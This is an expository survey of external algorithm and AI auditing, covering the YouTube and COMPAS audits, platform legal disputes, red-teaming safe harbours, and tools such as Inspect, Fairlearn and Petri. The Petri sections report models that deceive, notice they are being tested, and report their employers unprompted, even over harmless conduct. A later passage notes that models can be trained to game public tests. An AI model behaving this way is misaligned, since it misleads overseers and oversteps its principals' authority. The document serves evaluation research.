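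Mozilla's best-known finding is that 71% of the reported videos came from YouTube's recommendations. But YouTube has said that recommendations account for at least 70% of viewing time, so a similar share of reports would be unsurprising even if recommended videos were no worse than the rest. The reporting rates are more informative. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched and 9.6 of every 10,000 they had searched for. Mozilla describes the first rate as 40% higher, though its own figures give about 45%. The difference does not establish that the algorithm picks bad videos, since people who search for something have already decided that they want to see it.

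The volunteers chose themselves, and people who install a tool for reporting problems with YouTube probably differ from the average viewer. A few prolific volunteers can also skew the results. Mozilla excluded two who had filed 231 and 109 reports, when nobody else had filed more than 65. The report rate was 60% higher in countries where English is not the main language. YouTube may moderate other languages less well, but people in those countries may also be more willing to report, or Mozilla may have recruited a different sort of volunteer there.

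Mozilla also left "regret" deliberately vague. Research assistants reviewed about a third of the reports and judged that about 12% of the videos either should not be on YouTube or should not be recommended under YouTube's own rules; the rest were videos that somebody disliked. Still, volunteers can discover things an auditor would not have thought to test. Where Mozilla knew what a volunteer had watched beforehand, the recommendation was unrelated to it in 43.3% of cases. One person went from an Art Garfunkel music video to a video accusing a presidential debate moderator of bias.

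Mozilla had campaigned against YouTube's recommendations since 2019, and it disclosed that Google, YouTube's owner, supplies the default search engine in its Firefox browser in many regions. Mozilla offers the dataset for download, so sceptics can analyse it themselves. It later ran a follow-up study that used data from 22,722 people to test whether YouTube's user controls work.

### Public records and the COMPAS dispute

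When a public body uses an algorithm, freedom of information law may give auditors access to its actual decisions. The auditor finds the agency that holds the data, requests it, links it to later outcomes and compares the two. ProPublica chose Broward County for its COMPAS audit partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office supplied the scores of all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial, when the score helps decide whether to release someone, and used scraped court records to identify who reoffended within two years.

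COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10. ProPublica counted anything above 4 as higher risk, and had two years of follow-up for 7,214 people. Its counts for Black and white defendants were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

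Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk; these are its false-positive rates. Among people who did reoffend, it had given low scores to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

The developer, Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, disagreed. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objects that ProPublica's statistics did not account for the two groups' different reoffending rates. Northpointe asked what a given score meant for the person who received it. Among defendants COMPAS rated higher risk, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a judge could read the score in much the same way for both groups. Statisticians call the share of positive predictions that turn out to be right the positive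 predictive value, and an instrument has predictive parity when this value is equal across groups.

Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they could not both be satisfied. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Of $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend, and the instrument correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ of them, where FNR is the false-negative rate. If the predictive value is PPV, there must be $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false alarms for every correct flag. Dividing the false alarms by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

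$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

In ProPublica's data, the base rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If an instrument had a predictive value of 60% and a false-negative rate of 35% for both groups, the formula would give false-positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. The developer could lower the rate for Black defendants to 28% while keeping the same predictive value, but only by missing about 60% of Black reoffenders instead of 35%. As long as the base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, equalising two of these three measures across the groups leaves the third unequal.

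Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They started with calibration, which requires that, in each group, 30% of the people with a 30% score reoffend, and likewise for every other score. A calibrated score's average within a group equals the base rate $p$. Now let $x$ be the average score of people who do not reoffend and $y$ the average for people who do, and require both to be the same in the two groups. Then for each group

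$$p=py+(1-p)x,\quad\text{so}\quad \frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{x}{1-y}$$

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too. The one exception is perfect prediction, where $x=0$ and $y=1$ and the fraction is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that approximate fairness of all three kinds is possible only close to one of these two cases.

ProPublica and Northpointe were in effect auditing against different criteria, and the proofs do not settle which kind of fairness a court should want. If a high score leads to detention, unequal false-positive rates mean that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, a larger share of Black than white defendants lose their liberty. The same inequality looks quite different if a high score brings extra help.

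Official records also contain errors, because agencies create them for other purposes. "Reoffending" here meant a new arrest. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing.

Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had also made a mistake in building its dataset. It dropped people it could not follow for two years if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. This left 998 reoffenders in the data who should have been excluded, and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error changed the predictive values and the base rates used above. It did not affect the false-positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend, and it barely changed the false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held. Many researchers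 had already used the dataset without noticing the error, and Barenstein could find it only because ProPublica had published its data.

### Auditing what companies publish

Outsiders can also audit a company's documents without testing its systems. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how a company builds a model (including the data, labour and computing power involved), the model itself and its release, and what happens once people use it. The index team asks companies for transparency reports, fills gaps from public sources, scores each indicator and lets companies respond.

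The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), appeared in December 2025 and scored 13 companies. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model, which makes published test scores hard to interpret.

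The fall from 58 to about 41 probably overstates how much companies retreated. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators, scored several companies for the first time and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set stricter requirements for some disclosures. The earlier rise had a similar problem, since 2024 was the first year companies could submit new information directly. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, though the new indicators may account for part of that.

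A high score means that a company has disclosed a lot, not that the disclosures are accurate or that the practices they describe are good. Checking either usually requires the company's cooperation or the methods described above, several of which carry legal risk.

### When platforms object

Scraping and fake accounts often break a platform's terms of service. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that researchers who run sock puppets also tend to conceal that the accounts are fake, because otherwise the results would not be realistic. This is sound method, but it can look like fraud. It can also deceive bystanders. In one 2011 study, 102 automated accounts connected with more than 8,000 Facebook users who did not know they were dealing with software. Morosini and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having their accounts post nothing.

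In the United States, the most serious concern was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. If breaking a website's terms counted as unauthorised access, a researcher who created a profile for a fictitious job seeker to test a hiring site for discrimination could go to prison. Christian Sandvig, Alan Mislove, Christo Wilson and others challenged the law in a case that became *Sandvig v. Barr*. In March 2020 a federal judge held that breaking a consumer website's terms does not by itself violate the act, and dismissed the case because the planned research would not be a crime.

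Morosini and colleagues cite this ruling as allowing researchers to break platforms' terms, but that reading is too broad. The ruling concerned criminal liability under one law, and it came from a trial court whose rulings do not bind other courts. Companies can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract, so it seems wise that Morosini and colleagues also consulted a law clinic. In 2021 the Supreme Court read the same law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*. Mozilla welcomed that decision but thought it left questions about public-interest research unresolved.

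A company can obstruct this kind of research without going to court, as Facebook did with the Ad Observatory, a data donation project run by researchers at New York University. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the researchers stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its official advertising data. The company cited privacy and its obligations under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but an official at the commission replied publicly that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. The privacy concern was legitimate in principle, since an extension can capture information about people who never agreed to take part, but the researchers said that theirs collected advertisements and not users' personal data.

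X did go to court in July 2023, when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published critical reports on hate speech on the platform, based partly on scraped posts. X claimed that the group had broken its terms and cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. Much of the judge's reasoning was that advertisers had left because of what the group published, not how it collected the posts, so the ruling did not make scraping lawful in general. A smaller group might also have given up long before the ruling.

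In another 2024 ruling, which helps some scrapers, a federal judge found that Meta's terms did not bar Bright Data, a commercial data collector, from scraping public pages while logged out. The ruling is little help to sock-puppet auditors, who have to log in. Platforms also made research harder that year. In August, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers used to track public posts. Later in the year, X added a term setting damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses above a daily limit.

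### Safe harbours, flaw reports and Article 40

People who test AI models face similar risks. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that testers can lose access or receive legal threats. To find out whether a model will help build a weapon, for example, a tester has to ask it to, just as a malicious user would.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asked developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect the same researchers from account bans, either by letting trusted bodies such as universities vet them in advance or by giving them an independent appeal afterwards. The proposal protects only people who keep to the disclosure rules,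 which limits the risk of wrongdoers posing as researchers. Somebody still has to judge good faith, however, and the safeguard would be poor if the company under test did so.

Protection from lawsuits does not ensure that anyone acts on the findings. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a reporting system modelled on how software companies handle security bugs. Researchers would file flaw reports in a standard format, covering the system, the steps to reproduce the problem and its likely harm. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and protect the people who report them. A shared centre would pass reports on to other companies, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

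Developers have adopted this only in part. In the 2025 transparency index, OpenAI earned the point for disclosing enough about its AI bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and Anthropic did not. Some developers also offer researchers free credits to use their models, though they can withdraw the credits. In October 2024, American officials declined to exempt AI researchers from the copyright law against bypassing technical locks, partly because they thought the main obstacles, such as account bans, were not caused by that law.

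The European Union has gone further for the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its Digital Services Act requires these companies to commission audits, and Article 40 of the act also gives researchers two routes to data. Researchers at universities and non-profit groups can ask a platform directly for data that is already public. A national regulator must vet researchers before they can get internal data, such as data on how a recommendation system performs. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and study risks to the EU or measures to reduce them. This second route opened on 29 October 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would endanger security or trade secrets.

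The European Commission has begun to enforce the rules on public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from scraping its public data, and partly over its paid blue ticks and advertising archive. But an auditor studying a hiring tool, or a model that developers build into their own products, would usually have no claim under Article 40.

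Official access also makes researchers dependent on the platform, which controls what its research interface returns. They can check the interface only by comparing its data with what users see, so they still need to scrape. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* set out to make this comparison using automatically collected feeds.

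## Open source audit tools

Many of the audits described so far needed custom software, such as ProPublica's scrapers or Mozilla's browser extension. An open source audit tool is software of this kind that anyone may inspect, use and change, so later auditors can build on it.

### A catalogue of 390 tools

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build audit tools, and catalogued 390 tools. They use "tool" broadly, so the catalogue includes checklists and statements of principle as well as software.

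The search began in August 2022. Ojewale and colleagues listed 148 tools from academic audits, news articles, government reports, their interviews and their own experience. They then searched Google and GitHub (a site where programmers share code) for more, paying most attention to categories with few examples, and followed links from each tool to similar ones. By September 2023 they had 390. They revised their categories whenever new tools did not fit, and finally grouped them into seven stages of an audit:

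| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Decide which systems and harms to investigate | 43 | AI Incident Database |
| Standards | Choose and manage the criteria | 184 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Transparency infrastructure | Get controlled access to a company's data or model | 12 | Google's AI Test Kitchen |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without the company's help | 42 | Selenium |
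| Performance analysis | Measure and explain how a system behaves | 116 | Fairlearn |
| Audit communication | Present the results | 2 | Google's Facets |
| Advocacy | Press for change afterwards | 13 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

The counts total 412, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage. Ojewale and colleagues give slightly higher counts in one place, such as 126 for performance analysis, but the proportions hardly change. Nearly three quarters of the entries concern standards or performance analysis. They conclude that auditors have plenty of tools for evaluating a system, but few for finding harms, getting data or making a company answer for the results.

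In the interviews, too, difficulty getting data was among the most frequent complaints. A journalist described custom scrapers that "break all the time", and a government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant. The survey found no tools for doing this and no public registry of audit reports.

The imbalance is probably real, and may be larger than it appears, because the search concentrated on the categories with fewer tools. But the number of tools is a poor guide to how well they meet a need. Only 8% of the standards tools include any code or data, and 75 of them are statements of principle; another such statement would not help anyone audit a CV screener. The two most copied projects in the catalogue were Scrapy, a general program for scraping websites, and Selenium, one for controlling a browser. Programmers had copied Selenium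 7,762 times on GitHub, compared with 360 times for Fairlearn. A few good data collection tools can serve many auditors, though the interviewees still had to adapt them for each job. The catalogue consists mainly of English-language tools from Western organisations.

### Tools since 2023

The catalogue already included some software for testing language models, such as OpenAI's Evals. Newer programs of this kind, such as Inspect (May 2024) and Petri (October 2025), are also for performance analysis, which already had plenty of tools. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a follow-up that counts over 400 tools, repeats the complaint about neglected stages and adds that evaluation tools often work in only one language. Its author helped build tests in six languages and found that models' performance varied considerably between languages.

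Researchers have designed some tools for finding harms. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a system that helps ordinary users investigate image generators, discuss what they find and report it. In a three-week study, 45 people used it to audit Stable Diffusion, and ten people who work on generative AI in industry then assessed the design. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Ryan and colleagues designed audit tools with educators in Hawaii, where public schools have to teach Hawaiian language and culture and teachers worry about AI misrepresenting both. Neither project gives auditors a way to make a company act on the results.

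There is also little evidence on whether tools of this kind improve AI systems. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) reviewed 37 publications on evaluations of such tools and found that most evaluations looked at whether people could use a tool, not whether it changed how anyone develops AI.

### Running a test with Inspect

Applying several tools to the same audit question helps to show what each one does. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a recruitment assistant favours candidates with white-sounding names. The assistant uses a language model to read applications and decide whom to interview. The auditor has 1,000 CVs, each in two copies that differ only in the name.

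*Inspect*, a free program from the UK AI Security Institute, automates tests that would take days by hand, such as sending 2,000 CVs to a model. According to its documentation, a test has three parts. The dataset is a table of inputs, normally with a target answer for each. The solver determines what happens to each input, from a single call to the model to a long task in which the model uses other software. The scorer grades the result by matching text or by using another model. In the documentation's example, the dataset contains short stories in which somebody moves an object, each followed by a question such as where a character will look for it. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, collects its answer and has the model criticise that answer. A language model then grades the final answer against the target.

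The CV test has no right answers, so the auditor would instead label each copy with its name group and write a scorer that records "invite" or "reject". Inspect then runs the test and saves a log of the prompts, answers and scores. The auditor can repeat the whole test on another company's model by changing one setting. Inspect would also run a badly designed test, so the auditor still has to choose suitable names and write instructions like those real recruiters use.

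Inspect is in active use. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224*, dated 20 May 2026, has a licence that lets anyone use and alter the code, though the developers still label it a beta. The institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that more than 240 people have contributed and that a companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers over 200 ready-made tests. It also acknowledges that Inspect alone is not enough for serious testing, because evaluators need somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to track calls to model providers, and computing power. The institute published the playbook because each team had been building all this from scratch.

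### Comparing groups with Fairlearn

Fairlearn, a free package that began at Microsoft, compares decisions across groups. The auditor supplies a column of decisions, a column of group labels and, where they exist, a column of true outcomes, then chooses a measure such as the selection rate. Fairlearn calculates the measure for each group and the gap between groups. For the 2,000 decisions in the earlier worked example, it would return selection rates of 52% and 46% and a gap of 6 percentage points. Aequitas, another free package, does a similar job.

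If there are more than two groups, Fairlearn's usual gap measure takes the highest selection rate minus the lowest:

$$\max_g r_g-\min_g r_g$$

where $r_g$ is the selection rate of group $g$. This has a trap, because the gap between the extremes tends to grow with the number of groups. Suppose an auditor compares ten ethnic groups with 100 CVs each, and the system selects 50% of every group in the long run. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 points, and the highest of ten such rates will on average exceed the lowest by about 15 points. An auditor who reported that figure without a margin of error would be accusing a fair system of serious discrimination.

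The auditor also has to choose which fairness measure matters. Given data on true outcomes, Fairlearn could calculate both the false-positive rates that ProPublica used against COMPAS and the predictive values that Northpointe used in reply. It also doesn't account for the pairing of the CVs, so the auditor has to calculate the narrower margin of error for matched pairs separately.

### Probing conversations with Petri

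A fixed set of CVs tests only the situations the auditor wrote down in advance. A recruiter might chat with the assistant for half an hour and hint that they want someone who will "fit in". Petri automates such conversations.

The auditor writes a "seed instruction" in plain English, such as "Play a recruiter who asks for a ranking of two equally qualified candidates and then hints that clients prefer familiar names." Anthropic explains that an auditor model reads the seed, makes a plan and talks to the model under test. It can invent software tools for that model to use, make up their results, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript. In the current version, described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the judge scores each chosen behaviour from 1 to 10, citing particular messages to justify the score. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains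 how users can write their own seeds and scoring rules. The auditor in this example would need to do so because Petri originally focused on behaviour such as deception and flattery.

Petri can reveal behavior that nobody would have thought to include in a questionnaire. In Anthropic's early runs, models working inside fictional companies sometimes tried to report their employer for wrongdoing. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. The researchers changed one detail of the scenario at a time and found that models were more likely to report when their instructions gave them more autonomy or when the company's leaders were complicit.

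Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that absolute Petri scores depend on how many of the scenarios could provoke a given behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. A score therefore doesn't measure how often a system misbehaves in ordinary use. If the recruitment assistant discriminates in 8 of 40 Petri conversations, the auditor has learned, as with red teaming, what can set off discrimination, but not how often it happens to real applicants.

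The simulated conversations also have to be believable, since models often notice that they are in a test. Petri 2.0 added a filter that makes the auditor model rewrite implausible messages, and Anthropic's researchers rewrote many of the seeds. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models stated that they were aware of being tested. The researchers did not measure unstated awareness, which may have fallen by less. Several models also took less initiative after the changes, probably because the cues meant to prompt it now came later in the conversation, among routine material, and the models missed them. A better score could therefore mean that a model is safer or only that the cues were harder to notice.

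Petri itself can also go wrong, for instance when the auditor model fails to act out the scenario or the conversation becomes repetitive. The judge scores these faults too, and Meridian Labs advises users to check those scores before trusting the others.

Petri is under active development. In May 2026, Anthropic passed it to Meridian Labs, a non-profit whose founder, JJ Allaire, also created Inspect (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Version 3.0 came out at the same time, with an add-on for studying a single behaviour in depth and another, Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, that tests models inside the products people use. Dish currently works with three coding assistants, so it would not help with recruitment.

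### Reading the transcripts

The auditor now has thousands of transcripts. Some may help explain the gap in selection rates, for instance by showing the assistant commenting on the "background" of candidates with Black-sounding names. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Extensions*, a directory of add-ons, lists two programs for finding such transcripts, Docent from Transluce and Inspect Scout from Meridian Labs. Docent summarises transcripts, groups similar ones and searches them. The auditor supplies the transcripts and a question in plain language, and gets back passages that seem relevant.

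Such a search will miss some passages, so the auditor should also read a random sample of the transcripts the search did not flag. Suppose the search flags 100 of 2,000 transcripts, and the auditor reads 100 of the other 1,900 and finds nothing relevant. At the 95% confidence level, a sample of $n$ transcripts with no cases rules out only rates above roughly $3/n$, so as many as 3% of the unflagged transcripts, or more than 50, could still be relevant. To rule out a rate above 1%, the auditor would have to read about 300.

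The AI graders also need checking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* series includes a statistical framework for assessing their reliability, and the extensions directory lists a program that calibrates a grader's scores, optionally using trusted labels. Someone still has to produce those labels, deciding, for example, whether a remark about a candidate's "background" refers to race or to work experience.

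### Questions about data that stays with the owner

Invented CVs can't show what happened to real applicants. The recruitment company has records of this, but sharing them could breach applicants' privacy and reveal trade secrets. OpenMined, a non-profit, has been developing open source software to solve this problem since 2020. The software lets an outside researcher get answers to specific questions about a private AI system and its users without seeing or copying the system, or learning anything beyond the answers.

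In a typical arrangement, the company keeps the real records on its own server and gives the auditor a fake dataset with the same columns. The auditor writes a calculation, such as the selection rate for each ethnic group, tests it on the fake data and submits it. The company reviews the code, runs it on the real records and releases only the result.

Even simple totals can reveal information about individuals. If one answer shows that the company invited 412 applicants to interview, and the same calculation without one person gives 411, the auditor learns that this person got an interview. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to each answer. For a count, a standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8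 people. That would shift the selection rate of a group of 1,000 by about 0.3 percentage points, which hardly matters, but it would shift the rate of a group of 20 by about 14 points. The noise therefore reduces accuracy most for small minorities, whom an audit may have most reason to check.

A harder problem is that the auditor has to trust the company about what is on the server. If the company leaves out a region where the assistant performed badly, the calculation will run perfectly on incomplete records. The company can also refuse a question. Software can record which questions it refused, but only a contract or a law can oblige it to answer. OpenMined names Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute, and the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism, among the projects it has worked with. (How much access auditors need in order to detect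 a problem is a separate question, which later experiments address.)

### A prototype for examining a whole project

An auditor who has found that the assistant discriminates may still not know why the company built it, whether recruiters wanted it or who would notice if it got worse. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present a prototype, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, for examining these questions. They call it assurance rather than auditing because it covers how people built a system as well as how it performs. It also takes place throughout development and aims at improvement more than blame. Their "third party" only has to be outside the team responsible for the system, so an assessor from another department of the same company would qualify, although such an assessment would not be an external audit.

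The prototype is a set of free documents. One sets out what leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities should each do at every stage of a project, from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring it after release. The assessor uses a set of interview questions to check whether they did it, and collects data, code and records. The assessor then grades each aspect of the project on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for process and outcome. For example, a team that never considered how staff currently do the task is "lagging" on process. The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest is for cases where the assessor had too little access to carry out the assessment, so a company cannot avoid a poor grade by withholding its records.

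Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two systems. At a large private firm they interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already shut down. At a public agency they interviewed seven people about a system for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They found that the firm had built the document tool under pressure to show that the business was doing something with AI, and that its makers had not properly consulted the staff meant to use it. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for". Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance also reviewed the prototype. Most thought it comprehensive, but several worried that different assessors would give different grades.

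This is encouraging but weak evidence. The prototype's designers applied it themselves, and they used the first case to help write the grading scale, so that case was a poor test of the scale. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities. Most importantly, they did not collect data, performance results or documentation from either system, so the half of the method that concerns outcomes remains untested. By the prototype's standard, both systems might have qualified for the "inadequate access" grade.

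The experts also doubted that companies would volunteer. One, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom any organization" they had worked for doing so. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services and could gain from a market for them, funded part of the research, as did the US standards agency NIST.

### Repeatable results and shared costs

Openness makes an audit easier to check. If the auditor of the recruitment assistant publishes the code, the CVs and the logs, the company can rerun the test and point out mistakes, as Barenstein did with ProPublica's data. If the tool is secret, the company can blame unfavourable findings on a fault in the tool, and rejected applicants cannot challenge findings that clear the company. Some of the people Ojewale and colleagues interviewed wanted open methods for this reason. Yet 42% of the catalogue's tools for explaining a model's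 decisions were proprietary, compared with 22% of all its tools.

Public methods also attract useful criticism. The most popular performance analysis tool in the catalogue was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. Researchers could examine it in detail because its method is public, and they have argued that its results are easy to misuse and may not suit questions of fair procedure. Some official guidance still recommends such tools.

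Audits that use open source tools can still be hard to repeat. Petri's code is open, but its auditor and judge are often commercial models, which their owners may change or retire. An auditing team can reduce this problem by saving every transcript, so that others can score it again with a different judge, and by using at least one judge whose weights are public. Recording the tool's version also helps, because Meridian Labs warns that parts of Petri 3.0 are incompatible with version 2.0.

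Sharing also saves money. Apollo Research gave up its own testing framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, which had features that Apollo said would have taken it months to build. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* also praises the developers for answering complex questions within minutes or hours. METR built its testing platform on top of Inspect. Other people can also extend open source tools in ways their makers did not plan. For example, *A multi agent extension for Petri* extends Petri to tests involving several AI agents.

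The UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo and Petri's users now all rely on Inspect, so one error in it could affect all their results and make agreement between them weaker evidence that they are right. However, someone is more likely to notice an error in a widely used program. For an important finding, it would still be sensible to repeat a small part of the test with separate code.

### Abandoned tools, known questions and interested authors

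Open source audit tools need maintenance because websites change and scrapers stop working. According to Ojewale and colleagues, auditors have to make the repairs themselves. Worse, an abandoned tool may keep running and give wrong results. One interviewee suggested giving tools expiry dates. Interviewees also asked for long-term funding, and Mozilla's Open Source Audit Tooling project was one attempt to organise support.

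Inspect Evals is actively maintained and used, but it is under strain. On its *Inspect Evals* funding page, Arcadia Impact promised to deal quickly with contributions from outside programmers. The project has since passed to another non-profit, Generality Labs, which accepts code only from people it has approved in advance, according to *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. Others can report problems and upload logs as evidence. This is probably a reasonable way to protect quality when reviewers are scarce, and anyone may still copy the code and change their own version.

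Closed tools disappear as well. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, and researchers could not keep it going because they had neither the code nor the data. Open code at least gives users a chance to rescue a tool, if someone has the time and money. It helps less when the tool depends on a platform's cooperation, because it cannot restore access that the platform has withdrawn.

Another objection is that companies can train their models to pass a public test. This can happen by accident, because the text that developers collect from the internet for training may include the published questions. The recruitment company could also deliberately adjust its assistant to handle the auditor's 1,000 published CVs fairly and leave everything else unchanged.

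The best approach is to publish the program and keep the questions private. Inspect runs whatever dataset the auditor gives it, and Petri accepts new seed instructions, so publishing the code need not reveal the next test. But private questions make the results harder to repeat. An auditor could share them with a second auditor in confidence, or publish them after the audit and write new ones for the next. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer chip that OpenMined has explored for AI evaluation, might also let an auditor test a company's model without the auditor seeing the model or the company seeing the questions. Even if the questions stay private, a developer could use Petri to generate thousands of practice conversations and train a model on them. The model might then behave well in general, or only in conversations like Petri's.

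The companies under audit also write many of the tools. Microsoft started Fairlearn, and IBM created a similar package called AI Fairness 360. For-profit organisations built 75% of the transparency tools in the catalogue, compared with 19% of the tools for collecting data independently. A company can benefit without falsifying anything by building good tools for the problems it handles well and ignoring the others.

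Petri's first results illustrate the concern. Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models and found that its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which complicated the comparison. The ranking may well have been right, but Anthropic wrote the scenarios, chose what to score, and had used similar automated tests to assess its own model before release.

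Anthropic later addressed part of this. For Petri 2.0, it used auditor models from two companies and judges from three, and expanded the set to 181 scenarios. Both auditors ran every scenario on each model, producing 362 transcripts per model and, with three judges, 1,086 sets of scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed about equally well. In explaining Petri's move to Meridian Labs, Anthropic said that independence from any AI lab would help people see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs can change the scenarios and scoring rules, though it inherited both from Anthropic. It would be sensible for an auditor using Petri on a Claude model to write new scenarios and choose a judge from another company, which the open code allows.

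## Who audits: surveys and interviews

Anyone can download auditing tools such as Inspect and Fairlearn, but the power to get a company's data, make the company answer questions or publish findings varies by type of auditor.

### Kinds of auditor

Academics have developed many of the audit methods. They can spend months building a new test set, as Buolamwini and Gebru did for *Gender Shades*, and other specialists usually review their papers before publication. They are less effective at bringing about change. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) found that academic audits rarely came with demands for reform, and that many prominent ones were collaborations with large technology companies, usually about the companies' own systems.

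Journalists can make a finding hard to ignore. They also learn from public tips about harms that nobody has thought to test for. But they usually have to work without inside access, using tools they build themselves.

Campaign groups and public-interest lawyers can go to court on behalf of the people affected. The ACLU won an injunction in Idaho against welfare cuts that an algorithm had calculated for people with developmental disabilities. In Britain, legal action by the non-profit Foxglove helped end the Home Office's use of an algorithm to sort visa applications. Such groups sometimes lack the technical staff to run complex statistical tests.

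Consultancies and accounting firms gain access by contract, so they can read internal documents and interview staff. Some are small specialists, such as ORCAA and BABL AI, and others are large firms extending an existing business. Schellman's *New Report* describes the firm as a top-50 American accounting firm and the first accredited body to certify companies against ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, a 2024 paper, predicted that traditional auditors and venture capital would shape the field. In 2026, Anthropic partnered with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice.

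However, the client often decides what these firms examine and what they may publish. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, commissioned an audit from ORCAA and set its scope. HireVue later stopped using facial analysis, but only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce specialise in the most capable general models. They can test for dangers that few newsrooms or accounting firms could assess, such as a model deceiving its users. Developers sometimes let them test models before release, usually by invitation.

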